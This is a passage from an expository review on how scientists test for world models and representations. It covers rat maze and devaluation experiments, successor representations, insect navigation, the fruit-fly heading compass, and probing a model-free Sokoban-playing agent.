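The late-fed rats reached the food only at the end of their eleventh run, so it could not affect their turns until day 12. One meal then cut their errors by about two thirds. The always-fed rats had needed eleven meals to get that far. Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the layout while they wandered, which he called *latent learning*.

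The sudden improvement counts against the view that a rat's turns reflect only how often food has followed them, but it does not show that rats learn without any reward. The unfed rats' errors also fell by almost half, and getting out of the maze at the end of each run may have rewarded them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised them for teaching that behavioural theories cannot explain latent learning and that a map is the only explanation.

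### Spoiling a food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food, by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

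Rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the control rats. They could not have learned to do this during the test, because no food arrived. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, since the control rats had also been ill, and a later test confirmed that they disliked the free food about as much as the other rats disliked the earned food. If reward had merely strengthened pressing, making the rats dislike the food should have made no difference. The rats must have stored some link between pressing and that particular food.

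The animals may not have worked out that the food was now bad. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats were given an injection that made them ill straight after drinking, and the other half were given it six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. The next day, without sugar water, the rats injected straight after drinking did less of the final act than the others but just as much of the opening one. In a follow-up, all the rats were made ill straight after drinking, and only those that then tasted the sugar water again did less of the opening act.

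A rat may keep taking the first step towards a drink that made it ill until it tastes the drink again and finds it nasty. Robert Rescorla found that illness affected lever pressing and chain pulling without any re-tasting, but his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so those acts came closer to the reward. Balleine and colleagues think that acts close to a reward respond directly to its changed value, while earlier ones depend on the animal's last experience of it. On that account, the rat knows which act brings which food and how the food last tasted, but doesn't infer from the illness that the food will now taste bad.

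### When the old act persists

Heavy training can reverse the result. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed less for a spoiled food while overtrained rats did not, and many later studies found the same. Psychologists call such a persistent response a *habit*. The same animal can therefore seem to act from knowledge of the outcome early in training and from habit later.

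The amount of training poorly predicts whether an animal will act from a model or react. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had alcohol. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats adjusted to devaluation after one session but had become insensitive to it by the sixth.

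Habits have been even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, some of which repeated the only study that had succeeded. In that study, people pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos over one or three days. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that many apparent habits in this kind of experiment came from weak devaluation. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps may still want another, and will then keep pressing to get it. Continued pressing by an animal or person is therefore evidence of a habit only if the experimenter has checked that the outcome lost its value, as Adams and Dickinson did.

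### Changing the prize or changing the route

Passing is ambiguous too, because an agent can pass some revaluation tests without a full world model. Suppose an agent can go left from a starting point, through B to cheese worth 10, or right, through C to bran worth 1. It learns to go left. The experimenter then puts it down at B and at C, but never at the start, and lets it discover a change.

In a *prize swap*, the cheese has spoiled and is worth 1, while the bran now has honey on it and is worth 10. In a *route swap*, the foods keep their original values, but B now leads to the bran and C to the cheese. After either change, the agent should go right when it returns to the start.

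A model-free agent that stores only the value of each action has 10 for left and 1 for right. It updates those values only by going left or right from the start, which it hasn't done since the change, so it goes left both times.

A more flexible agent could store a *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each act, it keeps a list of the places it expects to visit afterwards, and it keeps a separate record of what each place is worth. The value of an act a is

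V(a) = Σ M(a, s′)R(s′),

where M(a, s′) is the expected number of later visits to place s′, with distant visits usually counting for less, and R(s′) is the worth of that place. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an agent can learn M by the same kind of trial-by-trial correction that a model-free agent uses to learn values.

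Here M(left, cheese) is 1 and M(left, bran) is 0, if distant visits count in full. After the prize swap, the agent has tasted both foods, so it values left at 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and right at 10. After the route swap, it has learned that B leads to bran, but M(left, cheese) is still 1, so it still values going left from the start at 10.

An agent with a full world model stores each step separately. Once it learns that B leads to bran, it can work forward from the start through B to the bran and assign a value of 1 to going left.

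| Agent | Values of left and right after prize swap | Values of left and right after route swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor map | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Full model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

Latent learning and devaluation experiments both change the reward but leave the rest of the task the same. In latent learning, food appears at the end of a maze whose corridors have not changed. In devaluation, the food becomes disgusting, but the lever still works as before. A successor map should therefore be enough for either, and Menezes, Zeng and Cheng confirmed this for latent learning in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026). Simulated agents that had explored a maze for 50 trials without reward later learned to reach a reward faster than agents that had not explored.

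The simulation also reproduced the odd finding that rats learn faster if their earlier unrewarded runs ended where the food will later be than if the experimenter removed them from any part of the maze. A successor map depends on how the agent has been moving, so runs that end at the goal give it more useful entries. It is not obvious why those rats would learn faster if they had only a map of the corridors.

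### Do people use a successor map?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and chose between the two opening pictures.

Momennejad and colleagues found that people changed their preference more readily after a prize swap than after a route swap. Stored action values predict no change in either case, and a full model that learns both kinds of fact equally well predicts no difference between them. A successor map predicts the difference, but it also predicts no change at all after a route swap, and people sometimes did change their preference. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine a successor map with something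 closer to a full model.

A full model that learns about routes more slowly than about prizes could also produce the difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated agent of this kind. Each new experience moves its estimate of a prize 90% of the way to what it has just observed, but its estimate of a route only 30%. In the cheese example, after one visit to each of B and C, a prize swap leaves left worth 1.9 and right worth 9.1, so the agent switches to right. A route swap leaves left worth 7.3 and right worth 3.7, so the agent still goes left. After a second visit to each, left is worth about 5.4 and right about 5.6, so it goes right.

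More visits to B and C could tell these explanations apart. The slow planner will catch up, but an agent with only a successor map won't, however often it sees the new routes, unless it returns to the start or mentally replays its earlier trips from there.

### A simple rule that looks like planning

The *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is designed to detect planning from hundreds of ordinary choices. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, the participant first chooses between two options, each of which leads to its usual place 70% of the time and to the other option's usual place 30% of the time. There the participant chooses again and may win money, with odds that drift slowly.

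Suppose choosing left usually leads to B and choosing right usually leads to C, but this time left leads to C, which gives a reward. Someone who repeats whatever choice was last rewarded will choose left again, while a planner will choose right because it leads to C more often. Researchers use the balance between these two patterns to estimate how much a person plans.

But Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. One such strategy is the rule "if the last reward came at C, go right; if it came at B, go left." An agent with this rule makes the same switch as the planner, but it only has to remember where the reward was and doesn't predict where either option leads.

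The rule works only while going right usually leads to C. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the experimenters therefore reversed the usual routes from time to time, so that an agent still following the old rule would go the wrong way. The reversals exclude the fixed rule but not a successor map, because every trial begins at the opening choice and gives the agent practice with the new routes.

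The original task also gives people little reason to plan. Suppose each place offers only one option, which pays 30% of the time at B and 70% at C. Someone who knows this and always goes right wins 58% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin wins 50%. Akam and colleagues point out that the task needs chance to separate the strategies, but that chance also reduces what a planner can gain.

### Shortcuts

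The usual test in navigation is to block an animal's route, or carry the animal somewhere else, and see which way it goes. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a "sunburst" maze to train 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked that path and opened 18 straight ones in a fan. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that led close to where the food had been.

Psychologists have often cited the shortcuts rats took in Tolman's sunburst maze as evidence that rats have a map, but Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the result rarely replicates. Across 47 published experiments, animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17%. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the one they had learned. In the original experiment, a lamp stood behind the food, and when the effect appeared in people, they were mostly following a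 similar visual cue. Rats may still have maps, but this maze is poor evidence for them.

### Ants carried away from home

Displacing desert ants gives much clearer results. Like the balbyter ants, they keep to their stored homeward direction. On unfamiliar ground they also run roughly the right distance, then search in widening loops around the spot where the nest would be if they had not been moved.

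In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 m from the nest to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them. On the way home, ants on stilts ran about 15 m before they began to search, and ants on stumps ran less than 6 m. When the ants later made both the outward and homeward trips on their altered legs, both groups searched at about the right distance.

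The results fit the idea that ants measure distance by counting steps. An ant that walks out on normal legs and home on stilts takes about the right number of steps, but each step is too long, so it overshoots the nest. If the ants had measured distance only by the ground flowing past their eyes, changing the length of their legs shouldn't have mattered so much. The experiment rules out reactive control, but a running total of direction and distance is enough to explain the run, without the ant knowing how any other places are arranged.

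### Do honeybees have a map?

Honeybees seem to do more than ants when displaced. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues moved bees that were about to fly home from a feeder and tracked them by radar. Like ants, the bees first followed the course that would have led home from the feeder. After some searching, though, many flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, from places where they could see neither.

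In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues put bees under anaesthetic for several hours to shift their internal clocks, which made them misread direction from the sun. The bees flew the wrong way at first, but then got home about as well as untreated bees. Cheeseman and colleagues took this as proof that bees use a mental map. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could have steered by matching the skyline to views they remembered, without using the sun or a map.

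A 2023 experiment by Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues is harder to explain that way. Foraging bees dance to tell others the direction and distance of food from the hive. The experimenters caught bees that had followed a dance but had never visited the food, and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course the dance indicated, which was wrong from their new position, but their later searching tended towards the food's real location. They could not have been matching a remembered view of the food site, because they had never been there.

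The bees may still have used only separate vectors. Suppose a bee is at a familiar place 300 m east of the hive and remembers that home is 300 m west. If the dance indicated food 400 m north of the hive, the bee can add the two vectors and fly 500 m, about 37° west of north. Holk Cruse and Wehner had already shown in 2011 that a simulated insect could take new shortcuts using stored vectors, without a single map of all the places.

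Remembering the direction and distance to the hive from each familiar place is not obviously an alternative to having a map, because together these vectors fix where the places are relative to one another. If the bee can combine any of them to plan a new route, it has most of what a map provides, but it has much less if it can combine them only with its current home vector or a vector from a dance. Experiments could test whether a bee at one familiar place can fly straight to another that it has always reached from the hive.

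In another displacement study, from 2023, Menzel and colleagues moved bees to unfamiliar country, where the bees searched along irrigation channels that resembled one near their hive. They had clearly remembered that channel, but they may simply have been following a familiar-looking line, which does not require any record of where the line lies in relation to other things.

### Steering ahead of the prey

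Dragonflies catch flying insects in under a second. In 2015, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues tracked the heads and bodies of dragonflies as they chased prey in the laboratory. Their results challenged biologists' long-held view that dragonflies use a reactive rule like the outfielder's, turning whenever the prey's direction changes.

When a dragonfly turns its body, the prey's image slips across its eyes unless its head turns to compensate. The head compensated for both the body's own movement and the prey's steady motion with almost no delay. A visual response takes tens of milliseconds, so the dragonfly cannot have been waiting for the image to slip. When the prey changed course unexpectedly, the head lagged by about that much. The body's turns also went well beyond what the reactive rule would produce, and seemed to line the dragonfly up with the prey's flight path.

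Mischiati and colleagues concluded that dragonflies have internal models of their own bodies and of the prey's motion. The timing of the head movements is good evidence of prediction, but the prediction may be simple. A circuit would explain these movements if it cancelled the expected effect of each turn and extrapolated the prey's current motion. Such a circuit would not let the dragonfly compare two possible chases before taking off.

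### Choosing a detour

*Portia* spiders seem to choose a route before setting out. In a 2016 study, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. They put each spider on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. To reach either box, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and take one of two roundabout walkways. All 15 species chose the walkway to the prey more often, although the spiders sometimes had to pass the wrong one first.

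That rules out the explanation that the spider just walks towards visible prey. Cross and Jackson attribute the choice to representation, but earlier work by Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggests that the spider may need to store very little. From its perch, *Portia* scans along the walkways and tends to turn back when it meets a gap, so it ends up looking mostly at the complete route. It could then choose correctly by remembering the direction in which it had looked most, without comparing imagined journeys.

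### The explanations that remain

In each case a simpler explanation than a full world model remains possible, though it's rarely pure reaction.

| Test | What a pass excludes | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Acts that only past food has strengthened | A successor map |
| Devaluation | A response stored without its outcome | A link from the act to a food, plus the food's last experienced value |
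| Route swap | Stored action values or a successor map, if the agent hasn't replayed old trips | A successor map that the agent updates by replay |
| Two-step task with fixed routes | Repeating whatever act was last rewarded | A rule linking the place of the last reward to an act |
| Two-step task with reversals | Any fixed rule of that kind | A successor map that the agent updates on every trial |
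| Displaced ants | Steering by present signals from the nest | A running total of direction and distance |
| Displaced bees that followed a dance | The dance vector alone, or a remembered view of the food | Vectors attached to familiar places |
| Dragonfly pursuit | Reacting only after the image has moved | Short-range prediction by a fixed circuit |
| Spider detours | Heading for prey in view | A scanning rule and one remembered direction |

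## What evidence from inside a system shows that a state is used as a representation?

The experiments on ants show that an ant stores a homeward direction, but not where in its brain or in what form it does so. Neuroscientists know much more about the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They can record from the cells whose activity tracks the direction a fly is facing, change that activity and watch where the fly goes.

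### A compass in the fruit fly

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen of lights. When the fly turned the ball, the picture on the screen moved as if the fly had turned. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they recorded from cells that divide a ring-shaped part of the brain into 16 wedges. Activity formed a "bump" about five or six wedges wide, which moved around the ring as the fly turned the ball.

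When the fly could see a bright stripe, the bump might merely have been following the stripe's image across the eye. The image and the fly's heading change together, so recordings made in the light cannot show which one the bump follows. Seelig and Jayaraman therefore also tested flies in darkness. The bump persisted and still moved when the fly turned, although it gradually drifted away from the true heading. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traces this movement to other cells, which signal how fast the fly is turning and move the bump around the ring.

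The bump's position can correspond to different directions in different flies, so two flies facing the same stripe can have bumps on opposite sides of the ring. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* calls such a system a compass if each cell stays linked to one direction for as long as the animal's current behaviour requires, even if the links are different next time.

### Four kinds of evidence

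Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, set out four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists look for when they claim that a neural response, r, represents a feature of the world, s. The response should be *sensitive* to the feature, *specific* to it, *invariant* to other features, n, and *functional*, which means that later processes use it. They define the first three as

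sensitivity = I(s;r)/H(s),

specificity = I(s;r)/H(r),

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s).

The term I(n;r|s) is the information that n provides about r when s is already known. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a simplified fly is equally likely to face any of eight directions, so H(s) is three bits. Its bump sits on one of 16 wedges, two for each direction, and is on each wedge of a pair equally often, so H(r) is four bits. We can always infer the direction from the wedge, so the sensitivity is 3/3, or 1. But we can infer only the pair of wedges from the direction, so the specificity is 3/4. If chance determines which wedge of the pair is active, the response is perfectly invariant to whether the lights are on. If the bump always sits on the first wedge of the pair in the light and the second in the dark, the lighting accounts for all of the remaining bit and the invariance is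 0.

Pohl and colleagues give no such formula for the fourth kind of evidence, because use depends on cause and effect. The best evidence comes from changing r directly while leaving the stimulus alone. In one experiment, researchers stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping rodents' brains whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the animals headed for the place where that cell normally fires. They had received no reward there, so the cell's activity must have connected the reward with the place.

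### What decoding leaves open

A *decoder* is a model that experimenters train to infer a feature from neural activity. Its accuracy measures how sensitive the activity is to the feature, so a good decoder shows that the activity carries information about it. But the brain may contain nothing that reads the activity the way the decoder does.

Information about a stimulus cannot increase along a chain of causes (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so complex decoders can identify objects even from activity in early visual areas. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give a simpler case in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. Pressing on your eye makes you see patches of light because retinal cells respond to pressure as well as light. A decoder could presumably detect the pressure from those cells, but scientists say the cells represent light, since that is the response that matters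 for vision.

Some researchers allow only linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the cells' activity, because a single neuron further along could do the same. This tests whether the information is usable, which Baker and colleagues distinguish from whether the system uses it. Pohl and colleagues doubt that such a limit is justified in advance, since a brain with many layers of neurons can also read complicated codes.

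Failure to decode information doesn't show that it is absent. If we pooled recordings from many flies without noting which fly each came from, a decoder would find no link between the bump's position and the heading, even though the link is obvious within a single fly. This is because the bump is offset by a different angle in each fly. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with a cell that is active only when exactly one of two conditions holds. The cell's activity alone carries no information about either condition, but anyone who also knows one condition can infer the other.

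Experimenters can get stronger evidence that a state is used by holding the stimulus constant and testing whether the state predicts behaviour. In one study, monkeys watched a transparent cylinder that seemed to rotate sometimes one way and sometimes the other, although the picture was the same. Activity in the visual area MT predicted which direction they would report. But some other part of the brain might have affected both the MT activity and the report.

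### Moving the bump

In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass cells at a chosen point on the ring in flies that were beating their wings under the microscope. The old bump of activity disappeared and a new one formed at that point. It stayed there after the light went off, then moved around the ring normally. The circuit therefore behaves like a *ring attractor*, a network that settles into a single bump that can sit anywhere on the ring, but the experiment did not show that flies use the bump to steer.

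Jonathan Green and colleagues tested that in 2019. A fly on a ball will often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a fixed angle to a bright bar, and it needs its compass cells to do so. While flies held such a course, the experimenters used a chemical to activate some of these cells, which shifted the bump. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to its earlier position. Nothing had pushed them off course, so they were correcting an error that existed only in the position of the bump.

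This is good evidence because the fly turned one way when the bump moved clockwise and the other way when it moved anticlockwise. A general disturbance in the brain might also make a fly swerve, but it would not explain this difference in direction.

Later work has shown how the fly uses the bump to steer. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe a circuit that compares the fly's heading with a goal angle and produces a signal to turn left or right. They also found that activating cells that hold the goal made flies walk in directions the experimenters had chosen.

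Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, identify three groups of cells that connect the compass to the circuits for walking. Each group receives a copy of the heading signal, shifted by about 120° relative to the others. In a simplified version, suppose that the goal lies at an angle d to the fly's right. One group drives right turns with a strength of cos(d − 60°), and another drives left turns with a strength of cos(d + 60°). The net turn to the right is

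cos(d − 60°) − cos(d + 60°) = √3 sin d.

If the fly is on course, d is 0 and the two groups cancel out. If the goal is 30° to the right, the first group's strength is 0.87 and the second's is 0, so the fly turns right. The groups also cancel out if the fly faces directly away from its goal, which could leave it stuck. The third group is most active then and makes the fly turn faster, so after a slight deviation to either side, the fly soon turns toward its goal.

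The bump is less useful in the dark than its persistence might suggest. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues found that flies with a visual cue could keep to one direction for days and repeatedly corrected for rotations the experimenters imposed, but walked in circles without the cue (*Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, 2025). But *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that freely moving flies have trouble remembering a direction if experimenters disrupt either the cells that keep the bump steady or those that shift it. The two kinds of disruption cause different problems, which is further evidence that the fly uses the bump as a short-term memory.

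The table scores the bump on the four kinds of evidence, with the metal strip of a thermostat for comparison.

| Kind of evidence | Fly's activity bump | Thermostat's strip |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Yes, within one fly, but less so after a long time in the dark | Yes |
| Specific | Yes for the bump's position, although the strength of the activity may depend on other things | Yes; little except temperature bends it |
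| Invariant | Largely, to whether a landmark is visible; the link between wedge and direction can change between outings | Yes, for example to light and noise |
| Functional | Yes; moving the bump makes the fly turn | Yes; bending the strip switches the heating |

### Representation or causal mediator?

The strip meets these four kinds of evidence at least as well as the bump does, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to establish representation in a demanding sense. Pohl and colleagues say they are describing how neuroscientists study representation, not what a representation is. But a causal mediator, the term Krakauer and Ramsey prefer for a state through which a stimulus affects behaviour, would pass the same tests. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard for representation, which might depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state.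 Their demand applies Ramsey's job description challenge to laboratory evidence.

The bump meets that standard much better than the strip. The strip's position always has the same effect on the heating, but the same bump position leads to a left turn with one goal and a right turn with another. If experimenters shifted the bump and the stored goal by the same angle, the fly should keep walking straight. Its steering cells respond to a relation between two internal states, and that relation matches the angle between two directions in the world. This satisfies the strict reading of "using a correspondence" that Artiga takes from Shea.

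A sceptic can still use the equation above to predict every turn without mentioning what the bump stands for. But the equation alone does not explain why these turns usually put the fly back on course. To explain that, we also have to mention that the bump's position normally matches the fly's heading.

It is less clear when the bump is wrong. The head of a fly on the ball is fixed, so the bump moves while the fly's real heading stays the same. Neuroscientists treat the bump as accurate because it matches the fly's heading in the virtual scene. But if the bump's biological function is to track the real heading, it is wrong for most of the experiment. Further recordings would not settle which description is right.

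Kenneth Aizawa objects instead to the framework's reliance on evidence that neural activity varies with something in the world. His *Evidence for Representation* defends *abduction*, in which scientists infer an unobserved state because it would explain what they observe. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner distrusted such inferences because a psychologist can invent whatever inner ideas would fit the behaviour. Aizawa replies that physiologists make them too. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained nerve impulses by supposing that the cell membrane contained particles, unobservable at the time, that controlled the flow of ions. Tolman likewise inferred rats' maps from their behaviour more than twenty years before John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found place cells in 1971.

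These cases show that abduction can be a respectable method, but they don't show which hidden state to infer. The results of many of the maze and shortcut experiments fit a successor map or a few stored vectors as well as they fit a full map. Krakauer and Ramsey's causal mediators are also hidden states that would explain behaviour. Aizawa acknowledges that the limits of such inferences are still an open question, and so is how behavioural and neural evidence support each other.

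In two other contributions to the same collection, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan reject the usual focus on what single neurons encode in their firing. They think neuroscientists who speak of representation should commit themselves to *latent structures* that govern the behaviour of the whole organism and could take many physical forms. The goal of a fly that returns to the same direction the next morning is a good candidate. The fly's brain may well store the goal in the connections between cells, where a recording of their firing would miss it. But a latent structure can guide behaviour without standing for anything, as the groove in Ramsey's toy car does on some accounts, so the proposal changes where researchers should look for a representation more than what would count as finding one.

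Kevin Mitchell would start from relations between an organism and its surroundings that are good or bad for its survival, and study them through its behaviour, learning and evolution. This approach suits a frog's response to prey, but it is harder to apply to a fly's heading, because facing north is good or bad for the fly only in relation to where it needs to go.

### How sure are researchers?

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 researchers and analysed the answers of 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Each participant read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them,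 responded to them or processed them.

A large majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations. Yet the average neuroscientist and psychologist neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the examples represented faces. Most answers were close to the middle of the scale, so opinion was not split into two camps. Participants were more willing to say that the brain responded to faces or processed them.

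Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions of the activity. Whether it came from one neuron or a whole area made little difference to whether participants called it a representation. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when an area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the evidence for this among neuroscientists was weak. Describing the area as part of a wider network made no detectable difference. When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house.

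The result about the wider network may conflict less than it seems to with the importance that philosophers attach to use. Participants learned only that the area was connected to others. They did not read about an experiment like Green's, in which changing the activity changed behaviour, and they might reasonably have thought that a connection was not enough. In a commentary with the same title as the survey, *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Richmond (2023) objects more generally that the survey's design does not suit its conclusion that scientists should reform or abandon the concept. In a later exchange, *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery also mention the option of keeping the concept imprecise, because a looser word can be shared across disciplines more easily.

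Andrew Richmond also co-wrote *Use and usability* with Baker and colleagues. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace contrasts that paper, which explains a representation's role by how a system uses it, with Pohl and colleagues, who emphasise the information it carries. The difference is one of emphasis, since Pohl and colleagues also require use. On either approach, successfully decoding information from a state would not be enough to show that the system uses it as a representation.

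### Information beyond what the senses provide

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose measuring representation with a single number. Let E be the state of the environment, S the current state of the agent's sensors and M its internal state. Their measure is the information that M provides about E beyond what S already provides:

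R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

They also write R as the total correlation among the three variables minus I(S;E) and I(S;M). The two versions agree, because both reduce to

H(E,S) + H(M,S) − H(S) − H(E,M,S).

If the internal state depends only on the current sensor reading, R is zero. This excludes purely reactive devices such as Braitenberg's cart.

In the T-maze, let E be the starting hallway and M a stored bit that records it. At the junction the sensors give the same reading after either start, so H(E|S) is one bit. The stored bit removes all of that uncertainty, so R is one bit. On the starting square the sensors already reveal the hallway, so R is zero. R averages 0.9 bits over a ten-step run in which only the first step reveals the hallway. R is zero throughout for the robot that follows a wall to the junction, provided that its sensors always detect which side the wall is on.

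Marstaller and colleagues tried the measure, R, on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The task resembles Beer's, but the blocks fell diagonally and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so an agent had to compare what it sensed at different times. The researchers evolved two kinds of network for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs of each. Networks built from logic gates reached a perfect score in 18 runs, and logic-gate networks with higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. The best artificial neural network got 77 of the 80 trials right, but the correlation among networks of this kind was −0.10, not distinguishable from zero.

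R does not measure whether a stored state is used or whether it is accurate. If a second stored bit copied the hallway but had no connection to the motors, its R would also be one bit. A stored bit that always recorded the wrong hallway, like the thermostat's reversed strip, would carry just as much information, so R would stay the same. A camera that has kept yesterday's picture of a garden has a positive R for the garden when it is pointing at a wall. Marstaller and colleagues say that a camera's internal states should not count because they are fully determined by its input, but that is true only of the picture the camera is taking now.

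R can also count information that a state does not carry by itself. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the agent looks left or right at random. Its sensor detects only whether the object is on that side. An internal state that records the direction of gaze carries no information about the object's position. But the direction of gaze and the sensor reading together determine the position, so R is one bit.

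In the fly, R depends too much on the lighting. When a single landmark is in full view, the fly's eyes already provide its heading relative to the landmark, so R for that heading is close to zero. If the lights go out, R rises because the bump now carries information that the eyes do not. Yet the same steering cells compare the bump with the goal in both cases.

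## How can these tests be run on policies learned by reinforcement?

Green and colleagues could shift a fly's bump only roughly, but researchers can read every unit in an artificial network exactly, set any unit to any value, and replay the same situation as often as they like. Many such networks are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour actions that have brought more reward.

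### What "model-free" means

Engineers call such training *model-free* if the agent learns a policy, or the values of actions, directly from experience and has no separate part that must predict what the world will do next. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) calls the choice between model-free and model-based methods methodological, and attributes the popularity of model-free methods to their simplicity and ease of scaling. The label describes only how the network was trained, not what it learned. The model-free agent in the cheese example chose by stored action values, but a network trained this way might not.

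According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, model-free policies tend to be closely tied to the rewards used in their training. Training on many goals can loosen that tie. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent has learned accurate values for a varied enough set of goals, how its world works can be deduced from those values. Suppose an action leads to square A with probability p and otherwise to square B, and that for one goal arriving at A is worth 10 and arriving at B is worth 5. If the agent values the action at 9, then 10p + 5(1 − p) = 9, so p = 0.8. If A and B are both worth 10, any p fits, and we need another goal for which their values differ.

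Letcher and colleagues recovered a model in this way from an agent that controlled a simulated arm and had been trained on only four goals, all concerning position. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, and these policies were nearly optimal even at reaching target speeds. As with recovery from a policy, this shows that a model can be worked out from the agent's values, but not that the agent uses one.

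### Six tests for a trained policy

1. *Remove or delay an input.* If the agent still acts correctly after a cue has gone, clearing its memory shows whether it stored the information there or in its surroundings.
2. *Change the rewards.* Training has usually stopped by the time anyone tests a policy, so a change that the agent cannot observe will have no effect. The experimenter has to make it visible, for example by moving a target. An agent that adjusts at once is not just repeating an old route.
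3. *Change the transitions*, for example by adding a wall partway through a task. Adjusting at once suggests that the agent works out routes, although it may also have learned a reactive rule for walls.
4. *Read the internal activity with a probe.* Success shows that the activity carries the information in a form that is easy to extract.
5. *Alter that activity.* If a pattern means "push this box left", replacing it with the pattern for "right" should send the box right. A mere drop in performance shows only that the activity matters somehow.
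6. *Allow extra computing time.* If the agent does better, it had not finished computing, but the computation need not be planning.

### An agent that plays Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies most of these tests to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

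Arthur Guez and colleagues designed this kind of agent in 2019. It has three layers, and each holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It keeps its numbers between ticks and between moves. Its design does not require it to predict the next board, and it learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Yet agents of this kind outperform MuZero, a program that plans with a learned world model, at Sokoban.

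Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that this agent would store its plan square by square, and looked for two features of each square: the direction in which the next box to leave it will be pushed, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each feature can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if no such push or step will happen.

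Bush and colleagues' simplest probe uses only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. For each of the five answers, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, then gives the answer with the highest total. Most squares have no further pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. They therefore scored each answer by F1, which combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged the five results.

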